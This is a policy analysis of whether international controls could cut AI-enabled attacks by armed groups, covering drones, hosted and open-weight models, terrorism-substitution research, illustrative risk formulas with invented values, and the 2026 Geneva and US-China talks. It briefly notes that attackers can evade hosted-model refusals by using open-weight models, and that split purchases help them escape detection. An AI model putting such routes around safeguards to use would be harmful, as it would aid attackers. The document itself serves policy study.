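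The result is fragile. That equation used data up to mid-1996, and when Enders and Sandler added the 14 quarters to the end of 1999, the estimate fell to 4.71 and was no longer significant at the usual 5% level. When they dropped two weak variables, it was 4.54 and barely significant. By one standard measure, a simple model with no policy variables fitted the data better. They also warn that a change could be due to another event at about the same time. Palestinian groups and left-wing European terrorists were stepping up their campaigns in the 1970s regardless of metal detectors. They consider the fall in hijackings a much more secure finding because it was so large and lasted so long.

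CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime-prevention measures, summarises a review that pooled five studies of airport security. Hijackings fell by about 6.3 per period and other attacks rose by about 6.8, with no significant change in the total. Other attacks appear to have fully replaced the prevented hijackings, but the studies share authors, and four of the five used data only from 1968 to 1988. The reviewers found only seven sound evaluations of any counter-terrorism measure in a search of more than 20,000 publications on terrorism.

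Other researchers doubt that the detectors account for so much. Landes, in *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking*, notes that American authorities caught every hijacker from 1973 to 1976 and that the sentences of 1972 to 1974 averaged almost 30 years. The United States and Cuba, the favourite destination, also agreed in February 1973 to punish or return hijackers. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a rational choice model*, found that checkpoints made new hijacking attempts less likely, and that diversions to Cuba fell once Cuba made hijacking a crime. When they separated hijackers by motive, however, they found that the measures they studied had significantly reduced hijackings by non-terrorists but not by terrorists.

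If the detectors did not deter terrorists from hijacking, they can't have pushed them into kidnapping either, and something else must explain the rise in kidnappings in the 1993 study. Nobody has fully reconciled the two studies, however. They cover different incidents, and the transnational series may include groups that behaved differently from the rest.

*A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* (Hsu and Apel, 2015) followed only groups that had attacked aviation before airport metal detectors were introduced, which makes them a closer comparison for a cartel or militia that already uses drones. Some other kinds of attack increased, but others decreased even though nobody had tried to prevent them. Criminologists call such a decrease a "diffusion of benefits", and it can happen when a group loses momentum or overestimates how far the new security extends. Groups therefore often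 switch to other kinds of attack, but not always.

Controls can change whom attackers target as well as how they attack. Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990) rated metal detectors the most successful of four policies, but found that stronger security at American embassies put other countries' diplomats at greater risk. If only rich countries enforced a regime on AI-enabled weapons, attacks using them could likewise move to places with weaker customs services.

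Agreements that added no physical barrier did worse. *UN conventions, technology and retaliation in the fight against terrorism* (Sandler, Enders and Cauley, 1990) found that international agreements had no discernible impact on terrorism. The UN conventions of that period mostly obliged states to prosecute or extradite attackers, and governments had reasons to break their promises when keeping them would have harmed their interests. The conventions didn't restrict access to anything, so the finding is limited evidence about a regime that does, though it suggests that signatures alone are unlikely to reduce attacks.

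Enders and Sandler explain the pattern with a model of a group that has limited resources, R, to divide between legal activity and attacks. If π is the probability that an attack succeeds, the group maximises

E(U) = π × U(W_S) + (1 − π) × U(W_F)

where E(U) is its expected satisfaction and W_S and W_F are its total gains, expressed as money, after success and after failure. A group also divides its attack budget among methods until the last dollar brings the same expected gain in each. A control that makes one method harder therefore moves money into the others. One that shrinks R reduces everything the group does. Real groups don't calculate like this, but the distinction is useful. Taking away one type of drone component invites substitution, whereas taking away money, safe territory or freedom to travel leaves less for any attack.

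Passport checks are an example of the second kind. *INTERPOL's surveillance network in curbing transnational terrorism* (2014) examines systems that let border officers check travellers against INTERPOL's databases. It estimates how many attacks the same countries would have had without the systems, which is stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison. Between 2008 and 2011, adopting countries had 1.23 fewer transnational attacks a year per 100 million people than they would have had otherwise, a reduction of about 60% for most of them. For France, that meant 0.79 fewer attacks a year. Some attackers may have chosen a country that didn't check instead.

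### Comparing the cases on five features

The number of suppliers matters because Lamberth and Scharre expect controls to work better when few countries need to agree. The effect on armed groups also depends on whether they can make the item themselves, whether civilians want it, whether governments give it away, and what could replace it.

| Item | Suppliers | Home manufacture | Civilian demand | State patrons | Substitutes |
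|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoulder-fired missiles | Up to 20 producing states | Very hard | None | Main source | Bombs, other targets |
| Chemical weapons | Few for nerve agents, many for chlorine | Hard for nerve agents | High for many ingredients | Rare | Explosives |
| Explosives ingredients | Thousands of shops | Possible with bought ingredients | Very high | Rarely needed | Vehicles, knives, guns |
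| Long-range missiles | Few states | Very hard | None | Almost essential | Long-range drones |
| Factory-made landmines | About a dozen states | Easy to imitate | None | Rarely needed | Improvised mines |
| AI-guided drones | Few module makers, many drone and board makers | Moderate, getting easier | Very high for drones and trackers | Useful, not essential | Piloted and fibre-optic drones |
| Hosted models | Five to ten at the frontier | Out of reach | Very high | Not needed | Other providers, open-weight models |
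| Open-weight models | Many, plus anyone with a copy | Unnecessary after release | High | Not needed | Older models, human experts |

The five earlier cases differ in several features, so they can't establish which matters most, but it seems to be whether groups could make the weapon themselves. They couldn't make either kind of missile, so its spread depended on patrons and badly guarded depots, which governments can do something about. Groups could make mines and chlorine bombs, and soon managed without factory supplies. Having few suppliers helped much less than expected in Yemen, because one willing supplier outside the regime was enough.

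AI-guided drones fall between these groups. A finished military drone is much like a shoulder-fired missile in that civilians have no use for it and an armed group will probably get one from a patron or a depot. Guarded storage and the destruction of surplus suit it best, especially once the war in Ukraine ends and both armies have more drones than they need. But the missile programme removed tens of thousands of expensive weapons over many years, while Ukrainian factories build that many drones with autonomy modules in a month.

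A drone that a group converts itself is more like a home-made bomb. Its parts have millions of legitimate buyers, so Europe's experience with chemicals is the better guide, and controls would work mainly through limits on bulk sales and reports from sellers. A cell that lost its explosives in 2017 had to make do with a van. A militia without autonomy modules has an unusually good substitute, because it can keep flying its drones by hand.

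Hosted models have no real counterpart among the older weapons, because the supplier keeps the model and gives users only access to it. Controlling that access is more like running an airport checkpoint, which every passenger has to pass through. Research on hijackings suggests that checkpoints can be very effective against casual offenders but are less effective against committed groups, who look for a way around them. For AI models, the way around is usually to use an open-weight model.

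Guarding depots and dissuading patrons from supplying weapons worked on missiles, but neither method can keep an open-weight model from attackers once its developer has published it. How much the model helps them then depends on what else the attack requires. Aum Shinrikyo struggled to make sarin even though the chemistry had been public for decades, so controls on materials can still obstruct a chemical or biological attack after the model is public. A criminal breaking into a company's network, however, needs little more than the model and a rented computer.

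## How much a regime could reduce AI-enabled attacks

Nobody can yet measure how many AI-enabled attacks a control regime would prevent, because no such regime exists and very few attacks are known. But a simple calculation can show that the effect would depend mostly on how many attackers need something the regime can withhold, and on how well they could manage without it.

### Attempts, success and severity

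Kempkey and colleagues divide the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into three factors:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is how often non-state actors attempt an AI-enabled attack, the success rate is the chance that an attempt works, and severity is the harm a successful attack does. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, a review of more than 60 articles and reports on terrorism risk, found that they generally define risk in a similar way, as a function of threat, vulnerability and consequence.

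Kempkey and colleagues then judge how smaller wars, combined with better AI, would change each factor. They consider three pathways:

- **Skills and equipment from war zones.** As AI advances, these are "highly likely" to raise the success rate, and there is a "realistic possibility" that they will raise severity. More attempts are unlikely, because training improves a group's skill and not its motivation.
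- **AI help with planning.** This is "likely or probable" to raise both attempts and success. Higher severity is only a realistic possibility, because a good plan doesn't supply materials.
- **AI-aided coordination between groups.** All three factors could rise, but the evidence is thin and confidence is low.

The terms "realistic possibility" (roughly 40–50%) and "highly likely" (80–90%) come from a scale that British intelligence analysts use. Kempkey and colleagues warn that these judgements concern the direction of a change, not its size. A "highly likely" rise in the success rate could be from 10% to 11%. The judgements also depend on armed groups getting access to capable AI, and if it spreads more slowly, the effects will be later or weaker. A control regime would target that access, but the judgements can't be used to calculate how much harm it would prevent.

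Controls differ in whether they reduce the number of attempted attacks, their success rate or their severity. Licences for autonomy modules mainly lower the success rate, because a group without the modules has to train pilots and cope with jamming. Limiting bulk sales and guarding depots better also reduce severity, because a group has fewer drones for each attack. Refusals by hosted models reduce attempts as well as the success rate, because some people would not try without help. Tracing and prosecution mostly reduce attempts, by deterring suppliers. *Benefit Cost Analysis for Counter Terrorism* sorts the benefits of countermeasures in much the same way, into deterrence, reduced vulnerability and milder consequences. A regime can make consequences milder only by keeping the most destructive weapons out of reach, since other services treat the wounded and restore power.

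The risk from an AI model also depends on how it is released. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* multiplies expected harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model that the public can use through a company's servers. The factor is lower if only vetted users have access, and it can be higher for a model with published weights, whose safeguards users can remove.

The same paper's model of hacking helps explain why blocking one step sometimes achieves a lot and sometimes very little. If every stage of an attack must work, the chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage, so halving the chance at one stage halves the total. But an attacker with two ways into a network needs only one. If each works 30% of the time, independently of the other, the attacker gets in 51% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.7), and still gets in 30% of the time if one is closed completely.

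### A simple estimate

An estimate of the regime's effect therefore has to allow for substitution. Let λ be the number of successful attacks a year that non-state actors would carry out with AI-enabled weapons if there were no regime. Four more quantities describe what the regime changes:

- s is the share of those attacks that depend on a controlled item.
- b is the share of those acquisitions that the regime blocks.
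- d is the share of blocked attackers who switch to something else.
- r is the success rate of the substitute relative to the original.

The regime blocks λ·s·b attacks a year. Some of the blocked attackers switch and succeed anyway, which brings back λ·s·b·d·r attacks. The new rate is therefore

λ[1 − s·b·(1 − d·r)]

The table applies the formula to two cases, a weapon that is easy to replace and one that is hard to replace. All the input values are invented.

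| | Cheap drones with free software | Advanced weapons supplied by a state |
|---|---|---|
| s, share needing a controlled item | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| b, share of acquisitions blocked | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| d, share of blocked attackers who switch | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| r, relative success of the substitute | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Fall in successful attacks | 1.7% | 38.7% |

In the cheap-drone case, the regime blocks 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of attacks, but the group carries out 72% of those anyway by flying the drones by hand, which works nearly as well. In the advanced-weapon case, the regime blocks 45% of attacks, and the group still carries out only 14% of those because it has nothing comparable to switch to.

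The fall in attacks cannot exceed s × b. Even if every blocked attacker gave up, a regime for cheap drones would prevent only 6% of attacks. Once substitution is counted, doubling the share of acquisitions it blocks would raise the fall from 1.7% to only 3.4%. The result for advanced weapons depends much more on the substitute. If home-made drones improved enough to raise r to 0.8, the fall would shrink from 38.7% to 19.8%. If other attacks fully replaced the blocked ones, as the pooled studies of airport security suggest happened with hijackings, d·r would be 1 and the total would not fall.

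Even a large reduction leaves a good chance of an attack. Suppose λ is 0.2 in the advanced-weapon case, or one successful attack every five years on average. If attacks are independent and occur at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−λt). The regime would lower that chance from 18.1% to 11.5% in any one year, but only from 86.5% to 70.7% over ten years. A government that promised to prevent all attacks over the decade would probably break that promise, even though the expected number would have fallen from 2 to about 1.2.

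Real attacks are unlikely to be independent, because one stolen shipment can supply several attacks and a successful attack encourages imitation. If attacks always came in pairs but their average number stayed the same, the chance of at least one attack in ten years would be 63.2% without the regime and 45.8% with it.

Bunn (2006) made a similar calculation in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*. The model assumed two capable groups, each with a 30% chance per year of trying to acquire a nuclear weapon or the material for one. Using assumed success rates for theft, black-market purchase and supply by a state, Bunn calculated a 29% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. If better security halved the success rate of thefts, cut that of black-market purchases by 40% and led each group to make 20% fewer attempts, the ten-year chance fell to 14%. The assumed values were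 also illustrative, and Bunn invited readers to substitute their own.

Bunn's model includes deterrence, which the formula above leaves out. A 20% fall in attempts would be much larger than the 1.7% reduction in the cheap-drone case, but few attackers would give up because of a control that stops 6% of attacks. Deterrence is more plausible for advanced weapons, because a group might spend months trying to acquire one, with an even chance of failing.

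Neither model can predict the actual number of attacks. According to *Nuclear terrorism and virtual risk*, published estimates of the likelihood of a nuclear terrorist attack differ by up to a factor of a billion. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objects to multiplying such factors because they are often correlated and because attackers adapt to what defenders do. Both problems apply here. A group that expects a refusal may choose another weapon from the start, so it would never be counted among the blocked buyers, and b and d would both be wrong. Cox prefers models in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each policy before choosing one. In such a model, blocking a weapon reduces harm by roughly the difference between the harm from the attacker's first choice and the harm from the second. The invented cases give much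 the same result, since they differ in how many blocked attacks come back mostly because of r.

### AI-enabled attacks and all attacks

The falls of 1.7% and 38.7% are in all successful attacks by these attackers, whatever weapon they use. AI-enabled attacks alone could fall further, because some attackers might go back to weapons without AI, such as drones flown by hand. If everyone who switched gave up AI, AI-enabled attacks would fall by 6% in the cheap-drone case and 45% in the advanced-weapon case. If everyone who switched found another supplier of AI, the falls would again be 1.7% and 38.7%. For cheap drones, a government that counted only AI-enabled attacks could therefore report a fall more than three times as large as the fall in all successful attacks.

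The effect on terrorism as a whole would be far smaller, since most attacks still use guns and ordinary bombs. Suppose that 5% of all successful attacks used AI-enabled weapons, another invented figure and probably too high for the present. The regime would then reduce all successful attacks by 1.9% in the advanced-weapon case and by less than 0.1% in the cheap-drone case. Nobody could confirm changes that small from attack statistics, because the number of attacks already varies more than that as wars intensify and subside.

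The number of attacks is also an incomplete measure of harm. If a substitute weapon, when it worked, did half as much damage as the original, expected harm would fall by 3.8% in the cheap-drone case, more than twice the fall in attacks. For advanced weapons, expected harm would fall by about 42%, not much more than the fall in attacks, because few substitutes succeed.

### A few weapons or many

The argument for controlling drones is much stronger if the aim is to limit the severity of attacks, which is why Russell wants to prevent large numbers of weapons rather than a few home-made ones. Controls would do little about two other threats he describes. Even small numbers of drones, piloted or autonomous, could in his view raise casualties in "atrocity" attacks from the tens to the hundreds. He also thinks remote assassination could become a bigger problem, because an autonomous drone needs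 no radio link that someone could jam or trace.

Buying more drones, however, gives the authorities more chances to notice. Suppose that each purchase has a 2% chance of alerting someone, independently of the others. A group that bought 25 drones separately, about as many as the FLA flew at Gao, would escape notice 60% of the time. For 100 drones the figure is 13%, and for 1,000 it is practically zero. The 2% is invented, but with any small chance per purchase, the overall chance of detection rises as the group buys more.

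The protection disappears if the group gets all 1,000 weapons in a single transaction with a sponsor or a corrupt depot officer, so checks on retail buyers would have to be combined with strict accounting for military stocks. Russell also proposes designing remotely piloted weapons with no connection between the onboard processor and the firing circuit, so that nobody could make them autonomous with a software update alone. Each weapon would have to be altered physically, which would be only a nuisance for someone with ten of them but a serious obstacle for someone with ten thousand.

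Preventing only the largest attacks could still prevent much of the harm. In a hypothetical set of 100 attacks, 99 kill five people each and one kills 5,000. A regime that stopped none of the small attacks but had an even chance of preventing the large one would reduce the expected number of attacks by 0.5% and expected deaths by about 45%. This is probably the best argument for regulating cheap drones, though it depends on a kind of attack that no armed group has carried out.

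In *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology*, Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argues that a mass-casualty drone attack is closer than most people think. An attacker who is willing to kill anyone doesn't need software to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and drones can already navigate indoors and follow people. Choussat is also pessimistic about controls, because the parts are common in consumer goods and any state that builds drones can say they are for civilian or conventional military use. Terrorist groups might get large numbers of drones by smuggling or from a sponsor.

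Several readers who replied to *Drone WMDs Don't Need Any New Technology* on the forum LessWrong doubted that terrorists could carry out such an attack. They cited the shortage of engineers, the difficulty of testing in secret, and the ability of intelligence services to catch plots that involve many people. They also noted that a rifle or a truck is much simpler. Some made an exception for groups that resemble states, such as Hezbollah and the Houthis. Choussat answered that the supply of autonomous drones will be enormous once a few major armies mass-produce them, which would leave plenty for smugglers and proxies.

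The doubters have the stronger case for now. In the Sahel, even groups with skilled pilots seem to be short of drones. But that shortage reflects current supply, and the military production Choussat describes could end it. A regime set up only after the first mass attack would have to deal with stocks that armies had already built up.

### The value of delay

A control that eventually fails can still be useful if defenders use the delay to prepare. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes the period between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread to malicious actors as crucial for preparing regulation or defences. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls such periods "adaptation buffers" and considers using them well more realistic, and less authoritarian, than trying to stop the spread. *Bare Minimum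 Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) counts the useful time from when a developer tells the government about the capability. A company that does not disclose a model it uses internally therefore leaves everyone else less time to prepare.

The advanced-weapon case can show how much a delay might help. Suppose that λ is again 0.2, that the regime works for three years and then collapses completely, and that new defences are ready by then and halve the success rate of later attacks. These figures are also invented.

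| Ten-year scenario | Expected attacks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| No regime, no new defences | 2.00 | 86.5% |
| Regime for three years | 1.77 | 82.9% |
| New defences after three years | 1.30 | 72.7% |
| Both | 1.07 | 65.6% |
| Permanent regime, no new defences | 1.23 | 70.7% |

A temporary regime combined with new defences prevents more attacks than a permanent regime alone, which supports Toner's preference. But most of the reduction comes from the defences, which prevent 0.7 attacks. The three-year regime prevents about 0.23 with or without them. If governments would have built the defences on the same schedule anyway, the regime's only effect is to prevent attacks in the meantime.

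Delay is worth more when it makes a defence possible. The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview did this by letting defenders start looking for software flaws before attackers, rather than on the same day. Drone attacks have no equally quick fix. Choussat points out that nets and energy weapons must be in place before an attack, and that a city is too large and cluttered to cover fully. A three-year delay might be enough to protect airports and government buildings, but it would leave most streets as exposed as before.

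Governments also have limited time to act. Choussat thinks non-proliferation and investment in defence work only before the threat is realised. Much of that time may have passed for small tracking models, which people can already download, but probably not for large coordinated swarms.

### How controls could increase the danger

Bunn notes that if better security made nuclear material harder to steal, material already stolen could become more valuable. Controls could likewise raise the price of autonomy modules already in circulation, which would reward an officer who sells them from a depot. Controls can also make supply harder to see, because some buyers would move from shops that keep records to private sellers and workshops that don't. The loss of information to investigators might then outweigh the benefit of blocking sales, especially in the cheap-drone case, where the regime blocks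 few sales. Bunn adds that determined attackers may respond to tighter security by recruiting more people and buying better weapons.

Controls can also deprive defenders of capabilities. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) calls restrictions on what models can do "blunt instruments" because they inhibit good uses along with bad ones. For example, removing a model's knowledge of virology might hinder both a bioterrorist and a scientist trying to fight a disease. Drone defence has the same problem, since companies that build interceptors and attackers both need software that can follow a small moving object.

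The formula gives a rough estimate of how much defences could weaken before the regime's benefit disappeared. In the cheap-drone case, the regime would do more harm than good if it made the remaining attacks even 2% more likely to succeed. In the advanced-weapon case, their success rate would have to rise by 63%. Slightly weaker defences could therefore cancel the gain from a broad control on cheap trackers, but would hardly affect the case for guarding advanced weapons. The margin is narrower if the controls weaken defences against every kind of attack. If AI-enabled weapons made up 5% of attacks, a rise of about 2% in the success rate of all attacks would cancel the benefit even in the advanced-weapon case.

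Enforcing nuclear non-proliferation has taken decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* The paper describes that effort as at least somewhat enforceable because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium. In the formula, s was close to 1 for nuclear weapons, and no control on ordinary drone parts could bring it near that level.

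### What experts have forecast

There appears to be no published forecast or survey of how far an international control regime would reduce AI-enabled attacks by non-state actors. Several surveys cover the likelihood of the attacks themselves. Kempkey and colleagues cite a 2021 United Nations survey in which 44% of 27 experts thought malicious use of AI for terrorism was "very likely" and 56% thought it "somewhat likely". On the forecasting site Metaculus, 90 forecasters answering *Will an aerial drone terrorist attack result in an injury or death* (2024) put the chance of a harmful terrorist drone attack in the United States before 2026 at 7%. Neither the experts nor the forecasters had to say what would make an attack more or less likely.

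A larger survey did ask about the effect of countermeasures, but in very general terms. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 AI experts over three rounds, letting them see each other's reasoning and revise their answers. Those who rated AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks gave an average probability of 21% that these would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion, by late 2030. Their average estimate was 12% if governments and organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce AI risks.

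That is a proportional fall of about 43%, and its similarity to the invented 38.7% is a coincidence. The question covered attacks by states as well as by non-state actors. Saeri and colleagues also deliberately kept the description of the countermeasures short, so the experts may have imagined different ones, such as export controls or better passwords.

The closest thing to a forecast of what controls would do comes from biology. *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) examines the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises answers from 46 experts and 22 forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% for 2028, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled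 half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That higher estimate fell to 0.4% if leading models were proprietary and protected against jailbreaks, and major economies legally required companies that make DNA to screen their customers and orders.

The safeguards would therefore remove 68% of the risk in that scenario. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that even a smaller increase in amateurs' abilities, along with AI help in planning attacks, could cause 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. But the experts were told to assume that the safeguards existed, whereas a real regime would have to get them adopted while open-weight models are only months behind the leading ones. The forecasters also badly misjudged how fast AI would improve. Most expected it to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3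 model had done so by April 2025.

The 68% figure would be a poor guide to drones in any case, because drones are sold in shops. Someone who wants to make a virus may have to order DNA from one of a limited number of specialised companies, which can check the order.

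## Whether governments would agree to it

Nearly every government would like to keep AI-enabled weapons away from the armed groups that threaten it, but few want limits on their own forces. A regime aimed only at non-state actors is therefore more likely to win agreement than a ban. Governments would still have to give something up, because some of them arm militias abroad and many profit from drone exports. In November 2026, governments meeting in Geneva postponed any decision on binding rules for autonomous weapons. The United States and China began talks on AI risks that year, but by early December they had not announced any restriction on who may obtain the technology.

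### Conflicting interests

A government can have reasons both to support a control regime and to oppose it. Türkiye has faced the threat itself, since Kurdish militants attacked a Turkish air base at Diyarbakır with small explosive drones in May 2021. But Turkish companies have sold armed drones to more than 30 countries. In November 2023, 164 states voted in a UN committee for a resolution expressing concern about autonomous weapons, while Türkiye abstained, as did China, Iran and Israel. Türkiye would probably accept a rule against supplying armed groups, provided it could decide which groups the rule covered.

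Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that rules for AI in weapons were as urgent as preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. In the same speech, he announced that Ukraine would open up its arms exports. Ukraine won't accept limits on its own army's drones while it is fighting for survival, and its manufacturers want foreign customers. But it has a strong interest in stopping diversion, since its own modules could end up with Russia.

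Iran probably has the least to gain from a control regime. Supplying the Houthis gives it influence at low cost, and it would have to stop under the regime. Rules about non-state actors would not have applied to the Israeli agents who launched explosive drones from inside Iran in June 2025, because they were acting for a state. Iran does suffer terrorism, but the Islamic State attackers who killed more than 90 people in Kerman in January 2024 used ordinary explosives.

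Democracies also arm non-state groups, and at a UN conference on small arms in July 2001 the United States blocked a proposal by African governments that every state agree not to supply them. It argued that such a rule would prevent anyone from helping an oppressed group defend itself against a genocidal government. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 has no such rule either, and Russia and India both complained about the omission when they abstained from the vote. A year later Russia was arming separatists in eastern Ukraine, so a government's support for the principle does not reliably predict its behaviour.

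China matters more than any other drone supplier because of DJI's market share. Since September 2024, Chinese rules have forbidden companies to export any civilian drone, whether or not it is on a control list, if they know it will be used for terrorism or military purposes. China therefore already accepts this kind of catch-all control in its own law. It is warier of joining a system that other countries run. It applied to join the MTCR in 2004, but the members never admitted it, mainly because the United States doubted its export controls.

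### Why access is easier to restrict than weapons

Two nuclear treaties give a fairly direct comparison between restricting terrorists and restricting states. The International Convention for the Suppression of Acts of Nuclear Terrorism requires states to punish people who make, possess or use nuclear devices for terrorism. The General Assembly adopted it by consensus in 2005, and all five permanent members of the Security Council have ratified it. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons bans the weapons for its members. 122 states adopted it in 2017, but no nuclear-armed state has joined.

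A government that joins the terrorism convention keeps its arsenal and risks little if a rival cheats. Under a ban, a state that secretly kept the forbidden weapon could win a war with it. Other states would therefore want inspections before they disarmed, but inspectors can't see a drone's software. A rule limiting access to weapons needs licences, customs checks and company records, which national officials already handle.

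Even so, negotiators needed most of a decade to finish the terrorism convention. Some governments wanted it to cover armed forces too, but the final text excludes what armed forces do in armed conflict and leaves open whether states may lawfully use nuclear weapons. An AI regime would probably need a similar exemption.

The convention was also easy to accept because it asks for criminal laws and better protection of nuclear material, which most governments wanted anyway, and doesn't make anyone give up a profitable export. The 2003 Wassenaar rules on shoulder-fired missiles did restrict exports, by limiting sales to governments, and both Russia and the United States accepted them. But almost every country has airliners to protect, and neither those missiles nor finished strike drones have civilian buyers. Ordinary drones and tracking software are also sold to civilians, so governments would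 find it easiest to agree to control finished strike drones, which armed groups now use least.

### The charge that it protects the strong

A regime against non-state actors would leave the armies with the most AI-enabled weapons free to build and use them. It would not have protected the three civilians killed at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, because the drone that killed them belonged to a state. Critics also object that governments would decide who counts as a legitimate buyer. A dictator's army could keep importing drones while the rebels resisting it could not, regardless of what either side had done. The American delegation made a similar argument in 2001, but did so to defend the United States' freedom to choose whom to arm.

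Developing countries have an older, economic complaint. In December 2021 the General Assembly adopted a resolution proposed by China that expressed concern about "undue restrictions" on exports of peaceful technology to developing countries. The United States and most of its allies voted against it. China and Iran have their own reasons to weaken supplier clubs, but many poorer countries share the grievance. The Wassenaar Arrangement, one such club, has no Arab members, and South Africa is its only African member. Mali, Burkina Faso and Sudan suffer drone attacks by armed groups but have no say in which exports it controls.

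Some Chinese scholars make the same objection about AI models. The May 2026 newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises the views of Cai Cuihong of Fudan University. She wants cooperation on high-risk problems such as cyberattacks but warns against a closed club of a few technological powers. Cai argues that China would not accept "being folded passively" into assessment or compliance systems that the United States alone had defined. She also warns governments not to use AI security as a general excuse for restricting open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange. Such restrictions would seriously affect countries that rely on downloaded models because they cannot build their own.

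The objection is strongest against broad controls on ordinary drones and general-purpose models. A farmer in Kenya would pay more or wait longer for a drone, while most of the companies earning money from licensed sales would be abroad. The objection is much weaker against controls on finished weapons, because keeping strike drones from JNIM protects people in the Sahel far more than people in Washington.

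Supplier states could reduce the unfairness by letting importing countries help write the control list, setting deadlines for decisions on civilian orders, and paying for customs equipment and training. These measures would cost little compared with a single large drone programme. Suppliers would find it harder to accept duties themselves, such as reporting the modules their armies lose or refusing sales to governments that pass weapons on. But a supplier that demands paperwork from farmers while ignoring weapons lost from an ally's depots will have trouble persuading other governments that the regime is meant to prevent terrorism.

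Critics could demand that states accept limits on their own autonomous weapons in return. That would be fairer, but it would tie the regime to a negotiation that has made very little progress.

### The November 2026 review conference

That negotiation takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties and protocols that restrict weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The parties have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years. They held their Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in the week of 16 November 2026.

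Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the governments that wanted a legally binding protocol, according to the legal news service Jurist. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states on their side, though Jurist describes them as supporting a binding instrument or open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons.

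The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) works by consensus, so either Russia or the United States could stop the majority. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) is a detailed account of how the text changed, written by a supporter of a treaty. Russia held up the conference on its first day by blocking the agenda. But a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted to finish within a year.

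By Thursday evening, the draft offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday it referred to a "framework protocol", a term that few delegates seemed to understand. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the majority offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both the word "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions. An hour and a half later, both were gone, and the states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

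A group of government experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide only after it is drafted whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" (quoted in Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate binding rules.

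The new mandate is some progress because it lets the experts draft an instrument, whereas their previous one, from 2023, was only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument". But one government can still block the text in 2028, or insist that it remain voluntary. Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules will have to negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions did. They could finish sooner that way, though probably without the countries that make most of the weapons.

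The dispute is about what armies may do with autonomous weapons and whether current law is enough. Almost none of it concerns non-state actors' access to these weapons, and neither Jurist's nor Løvold's account of the mandate mentions sales, leaks or terrorist groups. A treaty could still limit that access indirectly if it reduced military stocks, but a voluntary text would do less.

The convention's 1996 protocol on mines is a useful model, however. It forbids parties to transfer mines to any recipient other than a state or an authorised state agency. The United States, Russia and China are all parties to it. The experts could copy this rule for autonomous weapons. Russia would have less reason to object because the rule would not limit its own forces. The rule would cover finished weapons, but not the civilian drones and software that armed groups can convert.

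### The talks between the United States and China

The US-China talks began with an aim much closer to the proposed regime's. After President Trump visited China on 13–15 May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described talks on "AI protocols" as one of the visit's three most important achievements. He wanted the talks to stop powerful AI models from spreading to non-state actors, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

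No government document made public so far appears to support some accounts of a pact signed in May, so the pact remains unconfirmed. China's foreign ministry announced that the presidents had agreed to establish a dialogue between the two governments but did not describe its scope, and Bessent was referring to discussions that had not yet begun. The two governments had last held formal talks on AI risks in May 2024. Later that year, they agreed that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons.

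Bessent expected the new talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about 18. China's commerce ministry later confirmed that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They met in New York on 20 September, and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation. Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that the two sides did not discuss American chip controls.

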